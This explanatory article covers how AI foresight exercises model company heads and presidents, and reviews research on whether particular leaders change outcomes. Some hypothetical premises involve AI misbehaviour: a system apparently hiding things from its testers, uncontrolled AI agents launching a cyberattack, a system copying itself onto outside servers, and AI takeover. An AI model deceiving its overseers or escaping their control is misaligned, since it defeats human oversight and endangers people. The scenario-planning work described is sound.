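# How foresight exercises model the leaders and decision-makers of AI organisations

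## What it means to put a decision-maker into a foresight exercise

A foresight exercise is any structured attempt to think through possible futures, such as a written scenario, a role-play or a set of forecasts. Armies have used wargames since the late eighteenth century, and businesses, medical schools and governments later took up role-play. Researchers now apply the same methods to advanced AI, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that usually means a system able to do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that one centre at RAND, an American research organisation, has run hundreds of AGI crisis simulations.

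In most foresight exercises, someone eventually has to make a decision. For example, a company has built a system that worries its own testers, and the head of the company must release it or hold it back. To supply that decision, the designer of the exercise needs a model of the person making it, even if the model is only "a sensible chief executive".

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers cannot yet read a system's aims directly, so when leaders are warned of misalignment, the evidence tends to be circumstantial.

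The race is the competition among AI companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable systems first. A company that stops to examine a warning may lose its lead to a rival that keeps going.

### Scenarios, tabletop exercises and forecasts

A scenario is a written, step-by-step account of one way events could unfold. Many scenarios contain a branch point, where one decision determines what happens next. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the forecasters at AI Futures Project, splits into two endings at such a point. The writer of a scenario has to make a leader's choice believable to the reader, which is a fairly loose standard because a believable choice can still be unlikely.

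Some scenarios include almost no leaders. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five futures, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, that differ in how fast AI advances and how far power concentrates. Policymakers are meant to test their policies against all five, and for that purpose it matters little who runs the leading company.

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session in which people play decision-makers and respond to a developing situation in rounds. The facilitator advances the story with "injects", which are prewritten messages such as an email or a news article (*Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, 2024). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case from RAND. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials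 who advise the president. They first respond to a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out.

Each player needs a role that still works when the conversation goes in a direction the designer did not expect. Designers often supply a role sheet, a written brief on the goals, powers and character of the person to play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that roughly one action in ten should be something the player thinks the real actor would have a 10% chance of doing. Players who always choose the most likely action would never produce the surprises that real leaders do.

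How closely a player has to match the real decision-maker depends on what the exercise is for. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends tabletop exercises to improve crisis readiness and joint planning and to reduce misunderstandings between states. Officials can benefit from practising a phone call to a company head even if the player at the other end is nothing like the real one. But if the organisers want to know what the company head will do, a poor likeness makes the result unreliable.

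A forecast is a probability attached to a stated event. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, team members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI systems do not themselves take over. A forecaster can give such a number without writing any dialogue or motive, but has to weigh every path to the event, including paths nobody would bother to narrate. The tenfold spread within one team suggests that forecasters have little evidence to work from.

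### The people and the decisions they face

Foresight exercises usually have a small cast. The company roles are the chief executive, the board that can dismiss them, and the safety lead, whose staff test systems for dangerous behaviour. The government roles are the American president, a few security advisers, and the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party. Avin and colleagues used eight roles: the president and the defence chief of the United States and of China, and the chief executive and the head of the AI laboratory at Alphabet and at Tencent. *Intelligence Rising*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, describes a later version of their game, in which players also take the parts of officials' AI advisers and executive teams.

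Designers tend to give these people some version of five decisions.

- Release: whether to offer a new system to the public or keep it for use inside the company.
- Pause: whether to stop training or using a system until testers understand a warning sign. The safety lead can usually only recommend this.
- Disclose: whether to tell the government or the public what the company has built or found. An employee can force the matter by leaking.
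- Merge: whether to combine rival projects. In one AI Futures Project ending the United States pools its leading AI projects, and a small group of company leaders and officials ends up with power over the result.
- Negotiate: whether to accept limits on AI development in return for limits on a rival. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a proposal of this sort, a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China.

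Companies make most of the decisions about release, pause and disclosure, but treaties need a government, and mergers on this scale usually do too. An exercise with only company heads therefore leaves out some of the ways a race could end, while one with only officials treats the companies' decisions as outside events that the participants can't control.

### Four levels of representation

Designers put decision-makers into an exercise at four levels of detail: the organisation as a single actor, a role without a personality, a fictional character, and a named real person. A single invented example can show how they differ. A company called Halden plans to launch a new system on Friday. Its testers think the system may be hiding something from them, and Halden's nearest rival is eight weeks behind.

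At the level of the organisation, the designer writes, "Halden delays the launch by two weeks, because it can afford to," without saying who made the decision. This takes little work and suits an exercise that is mainly about something else. In Two Moonshots, a scenario covered in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report, players learn that the Chinese Communist Party "had decided" to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and they must advise the American president on a response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* had participants play whole bodies, including the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department and China. The drawback is that this approach leaves out disagreements inside the organisation. If Halden's safety lead would have resigned and taken the test results to a newspaper, the exercise won't show it. Nor can it show how a different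 chief executive would have acted, because it has no chief executive to replace.

Specifying an office without a personality adds a post and its duties: "You are the chief executive of Halden. You can delay the launch. You owe the board a report on Monday, and a large customer will leave if you slip." Whoever plays the part supplies the temperament. In the clearest real case, the RAND exercise about the cyberattack, Smith and colleagues told players to represent the interests and responsibilities of the post without modelling themselves on any past or present holder. The findings then do not become outdated when an election changes who holds the post, and people who have done the job can draw on what they know. Two of the four groups included current or former senior officials in roles they had direct experience of.

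Players bring their own habits to the roles they play. A cautious player makes a cautious chief executive, and organisers cannot tell whether that caution comes from the role or the player unless they run the exercise many times with different players. Players also portray some roles better than others. Avin and colleagues noticed that most people have at least some idea of what an American president cares about and can do, but far fewer know this about the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory. So the method is weakest for the heads of these organisations, the roles that set exercises about AI apart from other crisis games.

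The designer of an exercise can decide a fictional leader's temperament in advance. A character brief might read, "Joan Petrie founded Halden after a faster competitor destroyed her first company. She thinks outside testers are timid, and she has never missed a launch date." The organisers can then replace Petrie with someone more patient and keep everything else the same. They also avoid disputes about whether they have portrayed a living person fairly, which is why *AI 2027* uses an invented leading company. *No Man's Land*, a game by the venture capital firm Lux Capital, has an invented president named Branner and eight players in leading posts across AI companies, politics and defence. The weakness of a fictional leader is that the designer chose her traits, quite possibly with the ending in mind, and a reader who objects that no such person would ever run such a company has no record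 to cite.

A named real person has a record of statements and decisions. If such a person replaced Halden in the story, the role sheet would name someone who runs an actual company, include three quotations from their interviews about delay, and describe a launch they once postponed. Anyone can dispute the portrait with evidence, and events may later prove it right or wrong. The portrait also goes out of date when the person leaves the job. Players already have opinions about famous people, so even a carefully evidenced role sheet may still produce a caricature.

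Exercises mix these levels freely. Avin and colleagues named real companies but identified their chief executives only by office. Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a session in which one person played the US president, another played his chief of staff, and a third played the entire AI safety community. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* cites a political example that falls between an invented character and a real person: five exercises that Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice organised around an authoritarian candidate winning the American presidency. The premise was a type of leader, but the 175 participants included veterans of the first Trump administration, who had seen a particular president at work. Mixing levels is sensible enough when time is short, but a surprising result may come from the uneven detail, as when a vividly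 drawn president dominates a company that exists only as a name.

### Does it matter who is in charge?

Modelling a decision-maker's personality is worth the effort only if another plausible person in the same post would have produced a different outcome. This difference in outcome is called the leader effect, and people who think about AI disagree about how large it is.

On one view, competition and institutions drive events, and whoever leads an organisation will act in much the same way. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) draws on the prisoner's dilemma, a model in which two parties each do better by betraying the other, although both would prefer that neither did. Suppose a company head gives a score of 4 to racing while the rival pauses, 3 to both pausing, 1 to both racing, and 0 to pausing while the rival races. Racing scores higher whether the rival pauses (4 against 3) or races (1 against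 0), so any two people who accept those scores will race, however different their personalities.

Who the leader is can still matter, because different people may score the outcomes differently. A second company head might believe that a system built in haste will probably escape control, and so score racing alone at 2 instead of 4. Racing is still the better reply to a rival who races, but pausing is now the better reply to a rival who pauses, by 3 to 2. The decision then depends on whether this person trusts the rival to pause. Much of the dispute is about whether competition allows people who score the outcomes this way to get and keep the job.

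Recent history gives the structural view some support. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) describes national security leaders as reacting to circumstances more often than creating them. George W. Bush meant to reduce America's commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11; revolutions in the Arab world drew Barack Obama back into a region he was trying to leave; and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. These cases show that events set the agenda, but the structural view also needs evidence that another president would have responded to the same events in the same way, which they do not provide.

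Evidence from games is similarly mixed. Avin and colleagues report that in almost all of their games, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even when earlier advances had proved risky. This looks like an effect of structure, since different players behaved the same way. But the designers had given every player a map of technologies to unlock and dice to roll for them, and people given such a map tend to follow it. Avin and colleagues also report that safety agreements were easier to reach when players leaned towards cooperation, which is a leader effect, though an informal one.

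The opposing view is that a few individuals' choices will decide the outcome, and that AI will make such choices matter more than they have in the past. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power with AI. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers who might refuse. A workforce of AI systems loyal to one person would remove much of that need, and with it one of the main reasons to think institutions restrain whoever is in charge.

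This argument depends on structure more than it first appears to. In its story of a chief executive who takes over the world, AI Futures Project assumes outright that the man is hungry for power, and leaves readers to judge how dubious that is. It also assumes that his company has a commanding lead, because a single group could not act alone so easily with several rivals close behind. The leader has an enormous effect in the story, but only because competition no longer constrains him.

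AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, works from the other direction and is offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario's text, acknowledges that America has a wise president "by narrative fiat", while other countries must behave believably. The ten-year delay is large, but AI Futures Project chose it, and it depends on China's consent as well as on the president's character. The president proposes a deal that changes what China gains by racing, rather than simply refusing to race, because he reasons that his own government has no control while the race continues.

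One way to distinguish the two views is to compare stories that change one thing at a time. A list of follow-ups on the AI Futures Project blog includes a takeover story with the American president in place of the chief executive, and another with two or three companies of roughly equal strength, only some of them under power-hungry leaders. Comparing such stories would show how much weight their writers put on the person and how much on the competition. How much weight the person deserves is a question about real leaders, and it can be tested on the many presidents, prime ministers and dictators of the past.

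## Deciding whether the person matters: evidence from heads of government

In *Personality and Politics* (1969), the American political scientist Fred Greenstein distinguished two things people mean when they say a leader changed history. One is that events would have turned out differently if nobody had done what the leader did. The other is that another person in the same post would have acted differently. There is a leader effect only when both are true.

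### A president decides whether to halt an AI project

Suppose Halden, the fictional company whose testers distrust its new system, has started training a larger one. President Whitcomb uses her authority to order a halt to the training.

To judge whether the order mattered, the designer has to work out what would have happened without it. The new system might have escaped Halden's control, in which case the order mattered enormously. Halden's board, alarmed by the same test results, might have stopped the training three days later anyway. Or the rival, eight weeks behind, might still finish an equally dangerous system, in which case the order delayed the danger by eight weeks.

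To judge whether Whitcomb mattered, the designer has to ask what someone else would have done in her place. That person should be someone who could really have held the office, such as her vice president or the opponent she narrowly beat. If the intelligence agencies have proof that the system has copied itself onto outside servers, and every adviser recommends a halt, Whitcomb and the alternatives would probably all sign the halt order. If the evidence is one ambiguous test result and half the advisers call it a false alarm, Whitcomb might sign where her opponent would not.

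The answers can differ. Whitcomb's opponent might refuse to sign the order, in which case Whitcomb personally determines whether it is signed. But if the rival finishes the same system eight weeks later, the choice of president has changed the outcome very little.

Greenstein also described when a leader's personality is most likely to matter. People differ more in how they respond when a situation is new, complicated or contradictory, because training and custom give them less guidance. Their actions have more effect when events could easily go either way and their position lets them influence which way they go. An AI crisis could easily meet all of these conditions. But a designer who applies the tests by imagination alone will tend to confirm what they already believed, so it helps to know how much leaders have affected outcomes in the past.

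### Why leader effects are hard to measure

Comparing what happened under different leaders can mislead, because leaders don't arrive or leave at random. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* cites research showing that coups are less likely when an economy is growing well, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. A researcher who simply compared growth under long-serving and short-serving leaders would therefore credit the long-serving ones with growth that had helped keep them in office.

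Countries also choose leaders to fit the times. Suppose an AI accident frightens voters, and they elect Whitcomb because she promised to halt Halden. She keeps the promise. Any candidate who could have won that year would have promised the same. The accident caused both her election and the halt, although the halt looks like a personal decision.

An ideal experiment would assign presidents at random. The closest historical equivalent is a leader's unexpected death, because a heart attack or plane crash changes the leader at a time unrelated to the state of the country.

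### What happens to growth when a leader dies

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, compiled data on the national leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found 105 who had died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassin may be reacting to the state of the country. The rest died of natural causes or in accidents, and Jones and Olken could estimate a change in economic growth for 57 of them. Heart disease was the most common cause of death. The accidents included Harold Holt of Australia drowning while skin-diving and Samora Machel of Mozambique dying in a plane crash.

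For each death, they compared average economic growth per person in the five years before with the five years after. They left out the year of the death so that turmoil from the sudden handover would not be attributed to the new leader. Growth always varies from one five-year period to the next, but if leaders made no difference, it should vary no more around these deaths than at other times.

Jones and Olken measured this with a ratio, J, of the variation around leaders' deaths to the variation that chance would produce. A J of 1 means no leader effect. They got 1.31. To turn J into an effect size, they assumed that each new leader's quality is unrelated to the last one's, which gives

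effect = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

where σ is the usual variation in yearly growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the five years in each window. The result is about 1.5 percentage points a year. This is what a country gains from a leader one standard deviation above average, meaning better than about five in six of their peers. Over a decade that would make a country about 16% richer than it would otherwise have been.

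The average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero. Some countries did much better under the next leader and others did much worse, as one would expect if leaders differ and a successor may be better or worse. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death.

The evidence is decent but not overwhelming. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about 2 times in 100 on one of Jones and Olken's two tests, and about 6 times in 100 on the other. The effect disappeared, as it should, when they repeated the analysis as if each leader had died five or six years earlier.

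### Autocrats, democrats and ruling parties

Jones and Olken then split the leaders by type of government. The last column below uses their rank test, which measures how unusual each change in growth was for that country. A low figure is evidence of a leader effect.

| Leaders who died | Number | Chance of a result this strong if leaders made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 2% |
| Autocrats | 29 | 4% |
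| Autocrats in regimes without political parties | 9 | 0.1% |
| Autocrats in regimes with political parties | 15 | 60% |
| Democratic leaders | 22 | 11% |

For autocrats, the estimated effect of a leader one standard deviation above average rises to 2.1 points a year. For democratic leaders, J is 1.00, so there is no sign of an effect. Jones and Olken conclude that leaders matter where institutions are weak. The split by political parties fits this explanation, but the two groups contain only nine and 15 leaders, so the evidence is only suggestive.

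The table does not prove that democratic leaders are interchangeable. Twenty-two deaths are a small sample, and the test can miss an effect when successive leaders resemble each other. A party that replaces a dead prime minister with their deputy may get much the same policies, while the opposition's candidate would have governed quite differently. These deaths therefore provide little evidence about the effect of electing the opposition's candidate, which an exercise about an election has to consider.

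The type of decision matters too. Jones and Olken found that inflation changed noticeably after autocrats died, but they found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict. They add that wars are rare, so their sample may have hidden an effect. Halting an AI project or negotiating with a rival state is closer to security policy than to setting interest rates, which makes the findings on armed conflict the most relevant here, although they are also the least informative.

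Their later paper, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), looks at political change and war more directly. Whether an assassination attempt succeeds often depends on chance. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. Jones and Olken therefore compared attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed, using 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 were fatal. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after an attempt on one failed. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. The results on war were less clear, although small conflicts tended to intensify after a leader's death.

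This is good evidence that one autocrat's survival can affect a whole political system. But part of the gap may come from the failed assassination attempts, since an autocrat who survives one has a new reason to crack down.

### Which leaders made the difference?

Evidence that leaders differ does not show which ones were good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate the contribution of each national leader since 1950, with a method education researchers use to measure how much a teacher adds to pupils' test scores.

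They start with average growth during a leader's time in office. They subtract what was happening across the region in the same years, and part of what the country achieved under its other leaders. Then they shrink the remainder towards zero, because some of it is luck. Leaving aside differences between countries, the share they keep is

share kept = L² / (L² + N² / T)

where L is how much leaders typically differ, N is the random variation in yearly growth, and T is the number of years in office. With round figures close to theirs, 1.5 points for L and 5 points for N, a leader who serves five years keeps 31% of the remainder.

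Suppose growth under a prime minister runs 4 points a year above normal for five years. The best estimate of her own contribution is only 1.2 points, and the 95% range runs from about −1.2 to 3.7, so even this record is compatible with her having slightly reduced growth. A longer time in office reduces the role of luck but leaves fewer years under other leaders for comparison. Robert Mugabe, for example, governed Zimbabwe for about two-thirds of the years with data.

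Easterly and Pennings examined 646 leaders who had served at least three years and had complete growth records, and could not distinguish the effect on growth of 602 of them from zero. The other 44 are an odd group. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranks first, as many economists would have guessed. Deng Xiaoping is missing because growth in China was volatile and also high under most of its other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon appear among those with negative effects, partly because the method compares the United States with Europe, which was booming at the time.

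In their simulations, judging leaders by average growth during their time in office gave a typical error of 3.2 points. Assuming all leaders were identical gave an error of 1.5, and the best available method only reduced this to 1.3. A role sheet that describes a president as highly competent because the economy did well is therefore likely to be worse than one that leaves competence out.

The overall spread among leaders survives. Easterly and Pennings estimate that leaders differ by 1.33 points a year, close to Jones and Olken's 1.5. This is weaker support than it looks, because Easterly and Pennings's model assumes that luck in one year is unrelated to luck in the next. If a commodity boom lasts four years within one president's term, the model can attribute its effects to the president. Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler designed a test of how large a leader effect chance alone would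 produce, and economists have asked versions of the same question about company heads.

The contrast between autocracies and democracies also looks less sharp here. The estimated spread is 1.35 points among leaders in autocracies and countries that have moved in and out of democracy, and 1.04 points among those in established democracies. This gap is within the margin of error. Growth is much more erratic in the less democratic group, so its leaders may look more consequential than they are.

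These findings favour using a range of leaders in an exercise over a confident portrait of one. There is fair evidence that replacing the leader can change the outcome, but a country's results give a designer very little evidence of which leader is good.

### Does a leader's background predict risk-taking?

A designer who cannot use economic results might turn to biography. For *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis compiled the life histories of more than 2,400 heads of government from 1875 to 2004 and compared them with each leader's record of using force. The histories included military service, time as a rebel, education and family.

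The leaders most likely to start military disputes were former rebels and people who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. One explanation for the latter group is that they are comfortable with military options but have never suffered the consequences of using them. Former rebels have already taken an extreme political risk and succeeded.

These correlations are fully subject to the selection problem. A country with hostile neighbours may prefer leaders with military careers and also end up in more disputes. Horowitz and his colleagues adjusted for differences between countries, but they had no random event, such as a leader's death, to isolate the leader's effect. Readiness to use force may also be a poor guide to Whitcomb's problem, because it is unclear whether halting Halden is the risky choice or the cautious one. A former soldier might stop the project because it threatens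 national security, or continue it because stopping would help China.

Background data still help designers choose which presidents to include. A designer who makes every president a cautious lawyer leaves out kinds of people who regularly reach high office.

### Leaders who skipped the usual vetting

The political scientist Gautam Mukunda argues in *Indispensable* (2012) that how leaders reach office determines how much they can matter. Most political systems filter their candidates. A politician who spends decades in a legislature and then a cabinet has to satisfy colleagues at every stage, and those colleagues block people with strange ideas or bad judgement. The remaining candidates are so alike that it makes little difference which one wins. An outsider who gets in without this filtering may be very different from them, and so can matter more.

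The prediction is that leaders who skipped the vetting should include both the best and the worst, whether or not they are better on average. Mukunda tested this on American presidents, using their years in high office to measure vetting and historians' rankings to measure performance. He found that less vetted presidents were over-represented at both ends of the rankings. His leading example is Abraham Lincoln, who had served a single two-year term in Congress when his party passed over better-known rivals to nominate him.

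James Buchanan, Lincoln's predecessor, is an awkward case for the claim that outsiders' results vary more than those of thoroughly vetted leaders. He had been a congressman, a senator, a diplomat and secretary of state, yet historians usually rank him at or near the bottom. One such failure does not refute a claim about variation. But Lincoln and Buchanan both rank at the extremes largely because of the Civil War, which suggests that the rankings partly measure the size of the crisis. Crises also help outsiders into office, so an outsider's extreme results may be due to the crisis rather than the person.

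Mikhail Gorbachev is a more serious problem for the theory. He rose through the Communist Party for three decades, and the senior colleagues who chose him expected a capable reformer and did not foresee the end of the system. Ambitious people can learn which opinions will get them through the filter and keep the others to themselves until they have the job. Winston Churchill raises a different problem. He had spent nearly 40 years in Parliament by 1940, but Mukunda counts him as unfiltered because the party establishment had assessed and rejected him. That is a reasonable description of Churchill, but a rule that allows this sort of judgement is easier to fit to the past than to apply to a candidate whose results nobody knows yet.

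The leader deaths that Jones and Olken studied offer a partial check on Mukunda's theory that does not rely on historians' opinions. Autocrats who seized power in a coup had skipped whatever vetting their country had. One of the two tests showed substantial effects when these autocrats died and none when other autocrats did. The other test showed no clear difference, and each group had only 13 leaders. Deaths of autocrats who governed alongside political parties showed no effect, which also fits the theory, since parties select leaders as well as restrain them. Mukunda's argument is plausible enough to justify including an outsider in an exercise, but it doesn't predict which direction the outsider will take.

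### When to vary the leader

An exercise should vary the leader when all of the following hold.

- The decision changes what happens afterwards, and a rival or another institution would not soon bring about the same result.
- The leader can carry it out before anyone with the power to refuse is able to stop it.
- People with a realistic chance of holding the post would disagree about it, because the evidence is ambiguous or no procedure covers the case.

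If any of these conditions fails, an exercise can model the office without modelling the person who holds it. For example, a treaty that needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate depends heavily on people other than the president, so an exercise about it would do better to focus on the senators.

Whether the second condition holds depends on the decision as well as the country. An American president needs Congress to pass a budget but can order a nuclear strike alone. Designers should therefore ask what legal power Whitcomb would use to halt Halden, and how quickly a court could suspend her order. If a court would take several months, she is effectively unconstrained on this decision, even though she leads a democracy.

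If organisers have time for only two runs, they learn most from two plausible presidents who differ as much as possible on the decision at hand. They should hold everything else fixed, including Halden's lead and the advisers' evidence. If the route to office is uncertain, one of the two should be an outsider. If both presidents halt the project, or the rival finishes the same system regardless, the designer can leave out the president's personality and write "the president" from then on.

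## Deciding whether the person matters: evidence from company heads

At Halden, the invented company with the suspect new system, the chief executive decides about Friday's launch before any president hears about it. Researchers have far more data on company heads than on heads of government, because thousands of companies publish accounts every year and change their leaders fairly often. Since 1972, management scholars have used these records to estimate the "CEO effect", the share of the differences in company performance that is associated with who is in charge. Their estimates range from almost nothing to nearly 40%, and most of the disagreement is about the role of luck.

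### Splitting company performance into shares

Most of these studies measure performance by return on assets, which is a year's profit divided by the value of everything the company owns. Variance measures how widely these figures are spread, and variance decomposition divides that spread among possible causes.

The researcher adds one cause at a time, starting with the calendar year because a recession hurts almost every company. The industry comes next, followed by the company's own long-run average. The researcher then counts any remaining variation that lines up with the terms of different chief executives as the CEO effect. In a typical American sample that Quigley and Graffin (2017) cite in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, the year accounts for 3.6% of the variance, the industry for 11.8%, the company for 19.1% and the chief executive for 13.4%.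 The remaining 52% is unexplained.

Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor started this line of work in 1972 with a study of 167 companies from 1946 to 1965, and attributed 14.5% of the variance in profit margins to leaders. Scholars commonly cited the study as evidence that leaders hardly matter, until Thomas (1988) argued that it showed the opposite.

Both readings are possible because a share of variance is hard to interpret. It is easier to convert it into profit:

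typical difference between heads = overall spread × √share

In Quigley and Graffin's data, return on assets averages 4.6%, with a standard deviation of about 7.9 percentage points. If company heads account for 15% of the variance, a head one standard deviation above average adds about 3 points to the return. Even at 4%, such a head would add 1.6 points.

Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, list earlier estimates of the CEO effect ranging from 8.7% to 31.6%, mostly between 10% and 20%. The effect also seems to have grown. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, put it at 7.8% for 1950–69 and 15.7% for 1990–2009. The unexplained share of the variation in performance doubled to 47% over the same decades, so some of the apparent growth in leaders' influence may reflect a larger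 role for luck.

Hambrick and Quigley's estimate is 38.5%, the highest of these. They judge each head against the company's condition when that head arrived, instead of its long-run average. Lou Gerstner's record at IBM illustrates why. He took over a loss-making company in 1993 and left it healthy, but his successor did even better, which raised IBM's long-run average. The usual methods therefore rank Gerstner in the bottom quarter of chief executives, while Hambrick and Quigley's ranks him in the top tenth. The disadvantage of their method is that it attributes to the head nearly anything that happens to the company after the first day, unless the whole industry shares it. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, conclude that the much larger recent estimates are spurious.

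### How luck comes to look like skill

Suppose Adams heads a company for two years and Baker heads it for the next two, but a die roll decides each year's profit. The rolls are 6, 4, 1 and 5. Adams averages 5 and Baker averages 3, so Adams looks like the better manager. The squared distances of the four profits from their mean of 4 add up to 14. Replacing each year's profit with the average for that year's head reduces the sum to 4. The difference between the heads therefore "explains" 4/14, or 29%, of the variance, even though neither head affected profit.

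This wasn't an unusual set of rolls. With pure noise, the average share that heads appear to explain is

(number of heads − number of companies) / (number of yearly records − 1)

which is 1/3 for Adams and Baker. If they had served ten years each, it would be 1/19, or about 5%. Short terms are what make the problem serious.

In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, Fitza (2014) tested how much of the measured CEO effect could be due to chance, using data on large American companies from 1993 to 2012. With the real profits, he found a CEO effect of 17.7%. When he replaced every profit figure with a random number but kept the real names and terms of office, he still found an effect of 13.3%. He concluded that only 4% to 5% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

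Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise with slightly different data and got 18.0% from real profits and 11.0% from random ones. The formula above also gives 11.0% for their 3,627 heads, 1,399 companies and 20,348 records. But they objected to subtracting one figure from the other, because the random data is all noise, whereas industries and companies account for much of the variance in the real data, leaving less that could be attributed to heads by chance. A standard correction for the number of heads reduces the real figure to 13.0% and the random one to zero. They also used a multilevel model, which estimates how much heads differ as a group instead of taking each head's average at face value. It gave 21.8% for the real data and 0.1% for the random.

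That is a good answer to the die example, but unlike a single roll, real luck can affect profits for years, as when a product is a hit or the company is sued. Quigley and Graffin admit that their method can't separate the effects of such events from those of the CEO in office at the time. Mary Barra, for example, inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. Quigley and Graffin suggest that good and bad luck should cancel out over many CEOs. That is true of the average, but the CEO effect measures spread, and luck that is unrelated to ability increases it.

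In his reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) argued that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses. Rönkkö and colleagues reject both this claim and the very large estimates. Their model lets each year's performance carry over into the next, and they still find a larger effect than chance would produce. The most defensible conclusion is that CEOs do affect profits, but by less than is usually estimated.

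Foresight exercises need predictions, and predicting a company's results is harder than explaining past ones. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* tests whether knowing who heads a company improves predictions of results not used to build the model. Across 1,245 companies and 1,779 heads, findings from the older approach did not generalise well to such results. *Contextualized CEO Effect* reports that adding written information about the head's background and the company's circumstances increases the share of performance a model can predict by 3.54 percentage points. This gives modest support to role sheets that describe a person in a particular situation, but not to those that only list traits.

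### Movers, hospital patients and shuffled leaders

One way to separate the influence of a company's head from that of the company is to follow executives who change jobs. If an executive buys up rivals at one company and then does the same at the next, the habit probably belongs to the executive. *Managing with Style* (2003), by Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar, used this method. It found that managers differed consistently in matters such as acquisitions, debt and cost-cutting, and that heads whose first company was unusually profitable tended to do well at the second. But boards choose whom to hire, and a board that has already decided to cut costs will look for a cost-cutter and might have cut costs whoever it hired.

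Illness avoids this problem, because boards don't choose when their chief executive falls ill. *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon, compared Danish companies' results before and after the chief executive went into hospital. Profitability fell, particularly in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled staff. The hospitalisation of other senior executives had no similar effect. However, Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle used variance decomposition on American companies and found that other top managers matter too, though less than the chief executive.

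The hospital study is the strongest evidence that a head's work affects a company. It is weaker evidence that the choice between plausible heads matters, because a company may suffer when nobody is making decisions but do equally well under any competent replacement.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, came closer to that comparison. They measured how well the leader's identity explains an outcome, then shuffled the order in which each company's leaders served many times, keeping the length of each term the same, and checked whether the real order explained more than the shuffled ones. Lasting booms and slumps inflate the apparent effect of shuffled leaders just as they do for real ones, so the comparison allows for the kind of luck that was a problem in the earlier studies. This matters in practice because, for American mayors, even the shuffled terms "explained" 61% of the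 variation in employment.

Berry and Fowler applied the same test to politics, business and sport.

| Leaders | Outcome | Estimated share due to leaders | Chance of a result this strong if leaders made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders | Economic growth | 24% | 0.3% |
| National leaders, democracies only | Economic growth | 0% | 51% |
| US state governors | State revenue | 30% | under 0.1% |
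| US mayors | Employment | 7% | 43% |
| Company heads | Return on assets | 0% | 41% |
| Company heads | Cash holdings | 22% | 3% |
| Professional American football coaches | Wins | 21% | 1.5% |
| Professional basketball coaches | Wins | 30% | under 0.1% |

The result for all national leaders is close to what Jones and Olken found from deaths in office. For company heads, Berry and Fowler tested nine outcomes and found a statistically significant effect at the usual 5% level only for cash holdings. Even if company heads had no effect, nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance 37% of the time.

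This is strong evidence against the largest estimates of the CEO effect on profits, but weaker evidence against small ones. In most of the settings, the test reliably detects leaders who account for 15% of the variation but often misses those who account for 5%. Boards may also hire people of similar ability, in which case replacing one with another changes little even though the job matters.

Sport has clear goals and frequent results, yet individual coaches are still hard to judge. Using only the first four seasons of each football coach's career, Berry and Fowler could not show that any coach in the league's history was better than average. A designer should be at least as cautious about calling a company head brilliant after four good years.

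### How much freedom a company head has

Company heads differ widely in what they are able to do, and averages across all companies hide these differences. To explain them, Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein introduced the idea of managerial discretion in 1987, meaning the range of actions a head can take without owners, the board, staff, rivals or the law stopping them. They argued that discretion depends on the industry and the company, and also on the person, since a head who can't imagine an option isn't free to take it.

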